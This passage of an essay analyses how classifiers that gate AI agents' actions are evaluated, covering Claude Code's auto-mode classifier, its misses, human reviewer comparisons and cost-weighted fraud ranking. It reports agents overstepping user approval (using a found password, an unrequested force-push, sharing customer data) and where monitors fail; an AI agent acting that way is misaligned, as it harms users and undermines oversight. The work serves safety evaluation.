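The harm a command does can depend on the system it runs on. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of a database reset, which is routine in development but can be catastrophic in production, where real customers depend on the data. According to the paper, few benchmarks check whether a model adjusts to its environment, and existing ones judge safety by the instruction alone.

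A classifier that receives only the instruction has the same problem. Suppose the company's systems reset a database 10,000 times a month, and five of those resets hit a production database by mistake. If the command looks the same each time, all 10,000 get the same score. The best-calibrated score is 0.05%, half the base rate for all actions, so the five disastrous resets rank below many ordinary payments. Neither better labels nor more training data would separate them from the other 9,995. Yet the five make up only 0.5% of the month's harmful actions, so they can lower AUC by at most 0.005.

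### Ambiguous authorisation

Some actions are harmful only because nobody approved them. Deleting a folder of shared files is fine if its owner wanted it gone. A classifier has to judge whether an instruction covers the action, and instructions are often vague. An agent told to "clean up the old files" might delete ten temporary files or a department's archive, and the evidence of consent is the same in both cases. Actions with wider effects are more likely to exceed what the user meant, and they are likely to do more damage.

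*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how strongly apparent consent can affect a decision, although the example concerns AI agents themselves and not classifiers that check them. The agents were asked to share a file of customers' names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers with an outside marketing agency. When the user asked for a check for sensitive data first, eight of nine models acted safely. When the user instead approved the sharing of "standard marketing contact info" in advance and was then unavailable, all nine models shared the file, and most described the same contents as ordinary marketing information. This is a single scenario, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

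### Easy cases in the test set

A test set full of easy cases doesn't change the score of any costly action, but it can hide a low one. AUC averages over pairs, so if a share h of the harmless actions in the test set are hard to tell from harmful ones,

AUC = h · (AUC against hard harmless actions) + (1 − h) · (AUC against easy harmless actions).

Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.70 on a test set of some harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones that are hard to tell apart from them. The developer then adds 9,000 easy harmless actions, such as requests to read a file, and the classifier scores all of them below every harmful action. The AUC rises to 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.97, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

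The higher figure is correct if nine-tenths of real actions are that easy, but the easy actions don't take up reviewers' time. Reviewers spend it on harmful actions and the harmless ones that resemble them, and among those the AUC is still 0.70. If the costliest harmful actions look like routine administration, whether anyone reviews them depends on how well the classifier separates them from the harmless actions they resemble.

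Drawing equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases doesn't solve this. Owiredu-Ashley tested how well language models grade severity on 94 episodes above the lowest severity level and 94 random episodes at that level, so that easy cases would not dominate. Balancing the cases this way makes accuracy more informative, but it leaves AUC the same on average, because a random sample of the harmless cases has the same mix of easy and hard ones as the full set.

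Harmful cases that are easy to detect also inflate results. *ToolSafe* (2026) evaluates models that check AI agents' tool calls, which are the commands and other operations an agent requests. GPT-4o detected 96% of the harmful calls in a test set where the user's own request was malicious, but 60% in another where attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read. *ToolSafe* measures the models by accuracy, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), none of which takes cost into account.

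### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a test case for these explanations. By default it asked users to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of the requests. On March 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which a classifier makes most of these decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March 2026, describes the design. Fixed rules allow some routine actions. A classifier, which at that time ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks the others in two stages:

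1. A fast filter decides whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it does not object, the action runs.
2. If it objects, the model considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and either confirms the block or allows the action.

Auto mode blocks or allows actions instead of assigning them risk scores, so it has no published AUC. Anthropic published its error rates on three test sets.

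| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user approved, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. Cases are rare because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

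These rates allow a rough estimate of the AUC. Each action can be given one of three scores: the lowest if it passes the first stage, the middle if only the first stage would block it, and the highest if both stages would. With the ordinary tool calls counted as harmless and the 52 overeager ones as harmful, the AUC is about 0.96. Most developers would consider that excellent, although about one in six overeager actions gets through. The estimate is only illustrative because it combines two separate test sets.

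### What auto mode missed

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure. But it treated something in the session as approval without checking whether that approval covered everything the action would affect. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) but had not mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

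The miss rates fit this explanation. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and the whole pipeline missed 17%, so the first stage had flagged roughly six in ten of the missed actions before the second stage cleared them. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Mistakes about how far consent extends should matter most for actions with wide effects, which tend to be the costly ones. The March results cannot confirm this, because Anthropic published no costs for the 52 actions. The roughly nine actions that the classifier missed could have accounted for most of the potential loss or very little of it.

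In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 prompts that were deliberately ambiguous about an action's scope or risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked (95% interval 74% to 87%), compared with the 17% Anthropic reported. The researchers attribute the difference to a fundamentally different workload and do not see the two results as contradictory.

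Missing information also contributed to the low scores. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left these out so that persuasive text from the agent or a hostile web page could not mislead the classifier. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the agent may have looked the job up or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the command results, performance on the overeager actions got worse.

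Other facts did help in a trial described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. An upload that is routine in a team's private repository can be a leak in a public one. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic made other changes at the same time, and the attacks were artificial, but the result suggests that missing facts had caused a substantial share of the misses.

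### Auto mode compared with people

A classifier with these weaknesses may still be much better than the people it replaces. For the August report, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

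The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than the code's owner would be. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the results show that auto mode is good at recognising obvious danger, which the March report had already suggested. The study did not test cases of ambiguous consent, which accounted for most of the earlier misses.

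Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval by severity of harm. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database and 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

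This is evidence against the worst possibility, that auto mode stops trivial mistakes but lets through more severe ones than people do. The evidence isn't strong, because the data and the analysis come from the company that sells the product, and a model assigned the grades. Users also chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky projects.

The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose that each mode had 63 sessions with severe harm and that the pipeline flagged all of them, but that it flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode. The rates would then be the reported 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of severe cases. Neither rate measures loss recall, which is the share of the agent's attempted severe actions that auto mode blocked.

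### Evidence that errors fall on low-cost cases

In many classification tasks, the errors fall mostly on cases that matter little. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave every case its own cost and calculated

cost-weighted error = (total cost of the misclassified cases) / (total cost of all cases).

If every case costs the same, this measure equals the ordinary error rate. If it is lower than the ordinary error rate, the classifier's errors are concentrated on low-cost cases, as in the reported results for four real datasets and an artificial one. The last column of the table gives the result when training also weighted each case by its cost.

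| Dataset and task | Source of the costs | Ordinary error | Cost-weighted error | Cost-weighted error after weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw: toxic comments | Votes by several people | 5.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Turkey: injured birds in photographs | Votes by several people | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| NHANES: high blood pressure | Distance from the threshold of 130 mmHg | 21.7% | 14.8% | 14.5% |
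| iNaturalist: wild or cultivated plants | Confidence ratings by a language model | 11.7% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Artificial data | Almost fully predictable from the inputs | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On Jigsaw, the classifier's ordinary error rate is three times its cost-weighted error rate. The high-cost cases were not the neglected ones on any of the five datasets.

Weighted training helped little overall. It improved results on the turkey photographs, barely changed them on Jigsaw and the blood pressure data, and worsened them on the plant photographs. When Kang and Mussmann retrained the whole image network on the plants instead of only its last step, weighting helped slightly (9.3% to 8.8%). None of the several other methods they tried, such as showing the classifier high-cost cases more often, was consistently better than ordinary training.

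They suggest that cost-weighted training helps to the extent that the inputs predict the costs, which would explain why it worked on the artificial data, but they did not test this directly. They also cite Byrd and Lipton's (2019) finding that weights gradually lose their effect in large neural networks that can separate the training cases completely. In the database reset example, weighting the five ruinous resets more heavily would raise the scores of all 10,000 alike. Reviewers would have to check all of them, which would use up the company's entire monthly budget.

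### Clear cases and damaging cases

Kang and Mussmann's costs mostly measure how clear-cut a case is, which is not the same as how much damage an error does. For the comments and the turkeys, the cost of a case is the size of

ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)).

With ten voters, a unanimous case has a cost of 2.40 and a 6–4 split has a cost of 0.34. Unsurprisingly, a classifier makes most of its errors where people also disagree. But a forged $5 million invoice may be hard to recognise, while a $5 duplicate charge may be obvious. If costs were based on votes, missing the duplicate charge would be the worse error. Blood pressure is closer to a measure of damage, because a reading far above the threshold is both clearer and more dangerous than one just above it.

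These weights also vary much less than monetary losses do. In the ten-vote example, an error on a unanimous case counts about seven times as much as one on a 6–4 split, whereas for the company, a $1 million loss is more than 500 times the median loss.

The measure also includes errors on harmless cases. In Kang and Mussmann's datasets, the rarer class, such as toxic comments, tended to have the lower costs. Much of the good result on Jigsaw may therefore come from comments that everyone agreed were harmless, and the result does not show that the classifier caught the worst toxic comments. On that dataset, the cost-weighted error had almost no correlation (0.02) with a measure that puts extra weight on missed positives. Kang and Mussmann recognise that their assumption about importance may not hold, and note that developers can use external costs instead of votes where such costs exist.

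### Whether detection improves with severity

Research on harmful text comes closer to testing severity itself, and its results are mixed. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that attempts to disguise harmful text succeed much less often in high-severity categories, which agrees with the general trend in *BingoGuard*. But *SEA-Guard* (2026) compares several moderation models' scores with human judgments of severity on text specific to Southeast Asian cultures. The scores of three established models, Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, overlapped substantially across severity levels, and the models were too lenient on the most severe text. Such text may have been uncommon in their training data, in which case both findings would fit the rare-examples explanation.

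AURA-Eval seems the natural place to look for an answer about actions, because Shang and colleagues varied the risk of each situation by changing one factor at a time, such as how harmful the result would be, how many people it would affect or whether anyone could intervene. They produced 1,249 test items from 157 recorded agent sessions and ran 20 models on them.

The results are reported by kind of change, not by grade of severity, and they cover whether agents act safely, not whether a risk classifier flags an action. When there was no safe way to carry out the request, agents acted unsafely in 38% of the items with a more harmful result, 41% of those with a more vulnerable target, 57% of those that affected more people or systems, and 60% of those with less oversight. These averages come from different sets of scenarios, so the differences may not be due to the kind of risk alone.

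A comparison with the original scenarios controls for this better. Of 78 cases in which an agent had acted safely in the original, 14 (18%) became unsafe when the action affected more people or systems. With reduced oversight, 45 of 86 (52%) became unsafe. Higher stakes did not reliably make the agents more careful. However, some models may respond differently to the same scenario on different occasions, and the figures leave out changes from unsafe to safe. In 77% of the failures with wider scale or less oversight, the agent's written reasoning did not treat the risk as a reason for concern. In auto mode, by contrast, most of the examined misses occurred after the danger had been correctly recognized.

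### When to expect each pattern

A classifier should make most of its errors on less costly actions when it receives the features that make an action costly and those features also make the action look harmful. Commands that destroy many things at once are a good example. In a session described in Anthropic's August report, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete training jobs on hundreds of processors, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Developers can also write training examples of such commands without waiting for a disaster.

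Costlier actions are likely to receive lower scores when the cost depends on something outside the classifier's input, such as which database a command will reach, or on how far a vague approval extends. The same is likely when a costly action closely resembles a frequent harmless one. Fraud may also follow this pattern, even if the classifier receives all the relevant facts, because a thief has more reason to disguise a transfer of $1 million than one of $1,000.

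Ordinary payment errors may show neither pattern. The classifier receives the amount as part of the request, but most large payments are legitimate and a large amount is only weak evidence of a mistake. Costly errors would then be about as hard to detect as cheap ones, and AUC would be a fair summary of the classifier's performance. The company could also use the amount directly when deciding which payments to review.

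One classifier may handle all of these actions. The company's classifier could have a high overall AUC because it does well on a great many payments and refunds, even if it does poorly on a few changes to production servers. Anthropic allows for something similar by recommending, even after making auto mode the default, that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

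## Cost-weighted evaluation and ranking by expected loss

A company knows the amount of an automated payment before it runs. It can use that amount to evaluate classifiers, to train them, or to decide which payments reviewers check first. Research on payment fraud suggests that the last of these makes the largest difference. Most other automated actions have no stated amount, so the company must estimate what they could cost.

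### Total cost, loss recall and savings

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, assume that a missed fraud costs its full amount. Every flagged transaction costs the same fixed sum, because someone has to investigate it and contact the customer whether or not it is fraudulent. Applied to the company's actions, this gives

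total cost = losses from missed harmful actions + c × number of flagged actions,

where c is the cost of one review, here $20.

A total cost means little without something to compare it with. Höppner and colleagues therefore also report savings, a measure from earlier fraud research:

savings = 1 − (total cost / cost without a classifier).

The baseline is the cost without a classifier, either of reviewing nothing or of reviewing everything, whichever is lower. For the company, that is the $6 million a month it would lose by reviewing nothing. Savings are negative if using the classifier costs more than the baseline.

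Most operators have a fixed review budget, so they need to know the loss recall when the classifier flags only as many actions as reviewers can check. If reviewing nothing is the baseline, the two measures are closely related:

savings = loss recall − (review costs / total losses).

Suppose two classifiers each flag 10,000 of the company's actions in a month. Classifier C misses the costliest 10% of the harmful actions, and classifier D misses the cheapest 30%. The top-share formula gives their expected results.

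| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Count recall | 90% | 70% |
| Loss recall | 32% | 94% |
| Losses from missed actions | $4.09 million | $0.35 million |
| Review costs | $0.20 million | $0.20 million |
| Total cost | $4.29 million | $0.55 million |
| Savings | 29% | 91% |

Count recall is 20 percentage points higher for C than for D, although C costs the company nearly eight times as much. When two classifiers flag the same number of actions, loss recall and savings always rank them in the same order. When they flag different numbers, loss recall can mislead because it excludes the cost of the reviews. Reviewing every action would cost $20 million and give a loss recall of 100% but savings of −233%.

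### ROC graphs with varying costs

Loss recall at one budget doesn't measure how the classifier performs at other budgets. An ROC curve covers all budgets, but it counts harmful actions without regard to the size of their losses. As we go down the ranking from the highest score, each of the n harmful actions moves the curve up by 1/n, and each of the m harmless ones moves it right by 1/m.

In Fawcett's version of the ROC curve for varying costs, each action moves the curve by its share of the cost instead. The vertical axis becomes loss recall, and the horizontal axis becomes the cost of flagging the harmless actions above the threshold divided by the cost of flagging every harmless action.

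If every false alarm costs the same amount, say $20, the horizontal axis is still the false-positive rate, and the area under the curve is the loss-weighted AUC defined earlier. The horizontal axis changes when some false alarms cost more than others. For example, delaying a legitimate $2 million payment may do more harm than delaying a small refund. The area is then the probability that a randomly drawn harmful action ranks above a randomly drawn harmless one, where the chance of drawing a harmful action is proportional to its loss and the chance of drawing a harmless one is proportional to the cost of flagging it.

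Take four actions, ranked from the highest score to the lowest:

1. a harmful action that would lose $1,000
2. a harmless action that would cost $20 to flag
3. a harmful action that would lose $9,000
4. a harmless action that would cost $180 to flag

The ordinary AUC is 0.75, because the harmful action ranks higher in three of the four pairs. In the cost-weighted graph, the $1,000 action accounts for 10% of the losses and ranks above all the false-alarm costs. The $9,000 action accounts for 90% of the losses and ranks above 90% of the false-alarm costs. The area under this graph is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91.

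The company can also use the graph to decide how many reviews to pay for. Flagging another 1% of harmless actions costs about $200,000, which is 3.3% of the company's monthly losses. Lowering the threshold therefore saves money only while loss recall rises by more than about 3.3 percentage points for each percentage point on the horizontal axis.

### Why cost curves do not replace them

Cost curves may seem to do the same job. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, designed them for people who do not know in advance how common each class will be or how much each kind of error will cost. The horizontal axis combines the base rate π with the cost of a miss, c_H, and the cost of a false alarm, c_F:

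x = π · c_H / (π · c_H + (1 − π) · c_F).

For a given threshold, the normalized expected cost is

y = (1 − count recall) · x + (false-positive rate) · (1 − x),

which is a straight line. Where the lines of two classifiers cross, the cheaper choice changes. Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, describe a landslide study in which one model was best when x was below 0.8 and another when it was above. Land managers could choose between them without knowing the exact costs.

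However, the formula uses a single cost for all misses. With an average cost of $6,000 per miss, x is about 0.23 for the company, and the normalized cost is 0.030 for classifier C and 0.076 for classifier D. C has a higher count recall and a slightly lower false-positive rate, so the cost curves show it as cheaper at every value of x, although it actually costs $3.7 million a month more than D. Holte and Drummond state in a footnote that they assume one cost per class, and they refer readers to Fawcett for costs that vary within a class.

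### When to review an action

An operator who has both a probability and a possible loss for each action can work out which reviews are worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L its average loss if it is, r the chance that a review stops it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected cost is p·L. With one, the operator pays c and still bears the loss if the review fails, so the expected cost is c + (1 − r)·p·L. Review is cheaper when

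c + (1 − r)·p·L < p·L, which simplifies to p·r·L > c.

Höppner and colleagues derive the same rule for reviews that always work (r = 1), as a threshold for each transaction, which is flagged if p is above c/L. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation costs €10. The bank should investigate, even though the transfer is probably legitimate, because the expected loss is €100. If the company's $20 reviews always worked, the threshold would be a 2% probability of harm for an action that could lose $1,000, and 0.0004% for one that could lose $5 million.

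Reviewers don't always stop bad actions. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If r, the share of bad actions that review stops, were that low, reviewing a $1,000 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong would prevent an expected loss of only $13.60, less than the $20 cost of the review.

More actions may pass this test than reviewers have time to check. If all reviews take equally long, the company prevents the most expected loss by ranking actions by p·r·L and reviewing from the top until reviewers run out of time. The factor r affects the order only if reviewers are better at recognizing some kinds of harm than others.

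Suppose that reviewers can check only one of two actions, and that a review would certainly stop a harmful one. One is a $2,000 refund with a 30% chance of being fraudulent, so its expected loss is $600. The other is a server change with a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 million outage, so its expected loss is $5,000. Reviewers would check the server change if they ranked the actions by expected loss, but the refund if they ranked them by probability.

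Over 1,000 such choices, ranking by probability would on average prevent $600,000 in fraudulent refunds and let through one $5 million outage. Ranking by expected loss would prevent the outage and let through the refunds, but reviewers would find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000, instead of 700.

Ranking by expected loss also usually lowers a classifier's AUC, even when it saves money, because it moves up actions that are unlikely to go wrong but would be costly if they did. If the probabilities are correct, no other use of them gives a higher AUC on average than ranking by the probabilities themselves.

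The rule also assumes that the operator cares only about the average loss. A small firm that could not survive a $5 million loss should give the server change even more priority than the rule gives it.

### Training on costs: the 2020 fraud study

Instead of using costs only when choosing what to review, developers can build them into training. Höppner and colleagues trained classifiers to minimize the average expected cost,

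(1/N) × the sum over all N transactions of [y·(1 − s)·A + s·c],

where s is the score, A the amount, and y is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. A low score for a large fraud now costs more than a low score for a small one. Training even lowers the scores of frauds that are smaller than the cost of a review, because catching them would lose money.

They built one version with logistic regression and another with boosted decision trees, and compared each with its ordinary counterpart on two datasets. One contained 284,807 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The other contained 31,763 transfers from a large bank, 506 of them fraudulent. They repeatedly split each dataset into halves with a similar mix of small, medium and large frauds, then trained on one half and tested on the other.

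Cost-based training reduced costs on both datasets. On the card data, the average reduction per test was €2,006 for logistic regression and €169 for boosted trees. On the bank data, the average reduction was €0.62 per transfer (about €9,800 per test) for logistic regression and €3.25 per transfer (about €52,000 per test) for boosted trees. The cost-based logistic regression had the highest savings on the bank data but the worst F1, so a developer who selected models by F1 would have rejected it.

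All the models in this comparison, including the ordinary ones, used the threshold c/A, so the reductions came on top of any benefit from considering the amount at decision time. But the scores from cost-based training are hard to interpret. If the true probability of fraud is p, a transaction with score s has an expected cost of p·A + s·(c − p·A). This is lowest when s is 1 if p·A exceeds c, and when s is 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes the score toward a decision that already accounts for the amount A, and comparing that score with c/A counts the amount twice.

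### Weighting by amount or reordering the queue: the 2026 study

Giving large frauds more weight in training usually also increases the total weight on fraud, which might by itself improve results, as Wu (2026) points out in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*. Wu therefore compared two kinds of weighting with the same total weight on fraud. Class weighting gave every fraud the same weight, equal to the number of legitimate transactions divided by the number of frauds. The matched version kept the same average weight but made each fraud's weight proportional to the logarithm of the amount plus one.

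Wu also tested weights that were not matched in this way, and a method that leaves training unchanged and ranks transactions by the ordinary model's score multiplied by the amount. All the models were boosted trees, trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones. Wu used two datasets. Sparkov is synthetic, and its test set had 555,719 transactions with 2,145 frauds. IEEE-CIS contains real online card payments, and its test set had 118,108 transactions with 4,064 frauds.

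The table gives average precision and loss recall (Wu's "dollar recall"). Average precision summarizes the whole ranking and counts every fraud equally. Loss recall is calculated for the case where reviewers check the top 1% of transactions.

| Rule | Sparkov: average precision | Sparkov: loss recall | IEEE-CIS: average precision | IEEE-CIS: loss recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.930 | 99.0% | 0.548 | 18.8% |
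| Class weighting | 0.931 | 99.2% | 0.513 | 15.5% |
| Log of amount, matched total | 0.932 | 99.2% | 0.514 | 18.0% |
| Log of amount, unmatched | 0.934 | 99.3% | 0.503 | 17.5% |
| Amount itself, unmatched | 0.927 | 99.1% | 0.444 | 24.2% |
| No weighting, ranked by score × amount | 0.820 | 99.5% | 0.307 | 38.4% |

Every method recovers at least 99% of the money on Sparkov, so that dataset is too easy to show differences between them. On IEEE-CIS, matched amount weighting recovered more money than class weighting, but no more than the unweighted model. Weighting by the raw amount raised loss recall to 24.2%. Ranking by score × amount raised it to 38.4%, about twice the unweighted model's result, without retraining.

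Wu's tables omit count recall, but other figures in the study give some idea of it. On Sparkov, the top 1% is about 5,557 transactions. Under both class weighting and matched amount weighting, around 3,500 of these were false alarms. The remaining 2,050 or so were frauds, out of 2,145 in total, so count recall was about 96%. On IEEE-CIS, the top 1% is about 1,181 transactions, so no rule could have had a count recall above 29%. At the same 1% cutoff, ranking by score × amount recovered 38% of the money.

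With this improvement, more of the money held up belonged to honest customers. On IEEE-CIS, the fraudulent share of the flagged money fell from 89% to 33%. This does not raise the company's review costs if every review costs $20, but it matters if delaying large legitimate payments drives customers away. As a compromise, Wu multiplied the score by the square root of the amount. Loss recall was then 33.5%, still higher than with any of the training methods, and average precision recovered to 0.457.

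The amount was still useful as an input to the classifier. Removing every feature derived from it, such as the ratio of a payment to the customer's average, lowered average precision on Sparkov from 0.930 to 0.336. Ranking by amount alone gave poor average precision on both datasets, although on Sparkov the top 1% still recovered 83% of the money.

The two fraud studies can be reconciled. A transaction's score exceeds c/A exactly when its score × amount exceeds c, so Höppner and colleagues' ordinary models already used the kind of rule that worked best for Wu. Their study measured the further gain from training. They did not hold the total weight on fraud constant, and Wu did not test their training method, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the amounts. For a company with a working classifier, reordering the queue is the better first step because it takes little work and is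 easy to reverse. Wu's results also agree with Kang and Mussmann's finding that cost-weighted training helped little overall, but they come from one type of model and two datasets.

### Estimating the loss before an action runs

The main objection to ranking by expected loss is that operators rarely know the loss L. A fraudulent payment costs roughly its amount, but a command that deletes files comes with no such figure. Operators have to estimate L from what the action does, how much it can affect and whether anyone can undo it.

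*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the way banks estimate credit losses. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the amount at risk and the share it will not recover. For an AI agent, the amount at risk becomes the "blast radius", the records, accounts, systems or money that an action can reach. Recovery depends on whether someone detects the error and repairs it.

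Suppose an agent could overwrite 10,000 customer records that would cost $50 each to rebuild, so $500,000 is at risk. If there is an 80% chance that someone notices in time and a 90% chance that the backup then works, the company recovers 72% of that amount on average, and L is $140,000. If the chance of noticing is only 20%, L is $410,000. L for the same command can therefore differ greatly between departments with different monitoring.

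Reach can be hard to estimate because an action may affect systems it does not touch. Shang and colleagues separate the number of files, people or services an action touches from how much others depend on them. Deleting a shared configuration file touches one file but could stop every service that reads it.

Reversibility scores can be specific to each type of action. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) concerns an AI system that repairs server failures. Its scores, set with the help of 30 hand-labelled recovery records, run from 0.90 for rolling back a configuration to 0.10 for a restart. The system combines the score with the action's blast radius:

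rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius in the incident) × (1 − reversibility).

If the result is above a threshold, the action runs automatically; otherwise a person reviews it. This formula is unsuitable for estimating L because it divides by the largest blast radius among the candidate actions. If a restart has the largest blast radius, its confidence is 0.10 whether it affects three servers or 3,000.

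People can also disagree about what counts as reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change before someone reversed it. The comparison was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

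Their experiments also show that undoing an action can do damage. Restoring an old copy of a file deletes any work a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity because an action can cause serious harm before anyone undoes it or pays compensation.

Some systems use severity tiers instead of amounts. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a rule-based safeguard on 300 scenarios. The safeguard chose the right response (allow, warn, block or send for review) in 95.0% of cases, but assigned the right one of five risk levels in only 73.7%. A tier also needs a monetary value before anyone can multiply it by a probability. The levels on Owiredu-Ashley's severity scale, for example, are in order, but level 6 isn't necessarily twice as costly as level 3.

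### How errors in the estimate change the ranking

Inaccurate estimates of L can still put actions in the right order. If every estimate is half the true value, the ranking stays the same. Two actions change places only if one estimate is off relative to the other by a factor larger than the ratio of their expected losses.

In the earlier example, the server change had an expected loss of $5,000, compared with $600 for the refund. The server change still ranks above the refund unless the company underestimates the loss from the server change by a factor of more than about eight.

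| Estimated loss from the server change | Estimated expected loss | Reviewed first |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (correct) | $5,000 | Server change |
| $1 million | $1,000 | Server change |
| $600,000 | $600 | Tie |
| $100,000 | $100 | Refund |

Severity tiers can easily cause an error of that size. If the top tier is "above $100,000" and the company values every action in it at $100,000, the refund gets the review. The average loss in an open-ended tier is much higher than its lower limit. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2, it is six times the limit, or $600,000, which would make the two actions' expected losses equal. With an index of 1.1, it would be $1.1 million. Using the median loss would also understate the expected loss, because the median in the worked example is less than a third of the mean.

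Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated how ranking performs with imperfect estimates. They suggest estimating an action's consequences by multiplying a fixed severity for its tool by a factor for the action's scope, but in the simulation they added random error to known consequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Each simulated session had 20 actions, and the safeguards could check an action automatically, test it in an isolated environment or send it to a person.

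| Ranking | Sessions with a severe failure | Mean harm per session | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Probability of failure | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Estimated consequence | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Ranking by the product gave the lowest total harm. It also sent almost twice as many actions to a person as ranking by probability did, but the extra reviews do not explain most of the difference in harm. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which weighs the remaining expected harm against the cost of each kind of check, sent 8.7% of actions to a person and had a mean harm of 0.123. All these results depend on assumed success rates, such as 96% for human approval.

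Halving every consequence estimate raised the share of sessions with a severe failure under that method from 7.0% to 18.8%. This didn't change the order of the actions, but the method also compares expected harm with fixed costs and allows human approval only when the estimated consequence is at least 0.55. Nearly every halved estimate would have been below that limit. An operator who ranks actions can therefore tolerate a uniform error that would be serious for one who uses fixed thresholds.

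Rough estimates perform better in the simulation than they would with heavy-tailed losses. Consequences are capped at 1 and most are above 0.02, so the largest are only about 50 times the smallest. A capped scale may give a $1 million loss and a $50 million loss the same value.

Errors in estimating losses matter most when they depend on the size of the loss. If the errors are random, the company wastes some reviews and misses some costly actions, but large losses still tend to rank high. If the company underestimates the largest losses, ranking by expected loss can miss the costliest actions, just as ranking by probability can. At Knight Capital, for instance, an estimate based on the size of one customer order would not have included the millions of unwanted trades that followed.

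### Limiting the loss instead

An operator can limit L instead of relying on an estimate of it. The simplest way is to require approval for every action whose possible loss exceeds a cap, whatever its risk score. In the company's case, harmful actions that cost more than $50,000 account for about 46% of the expected loss. Reviewing every action that could lose that much would cover this share even if the classifier scored them all low, provided they fit within the review budget.

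*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) combines caps with a total budget. It sorts actions into seven classes according to whether they move money, commit an outside party or make irreversible changes. A fixed cap separates small payments from large ones. Before an action in a higher-risk class runs, the system sets aside a reserve based on a cautious estimate of the action's loss. If the reserve exceeds the remaining budget, the system substitutes a safer action, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve.

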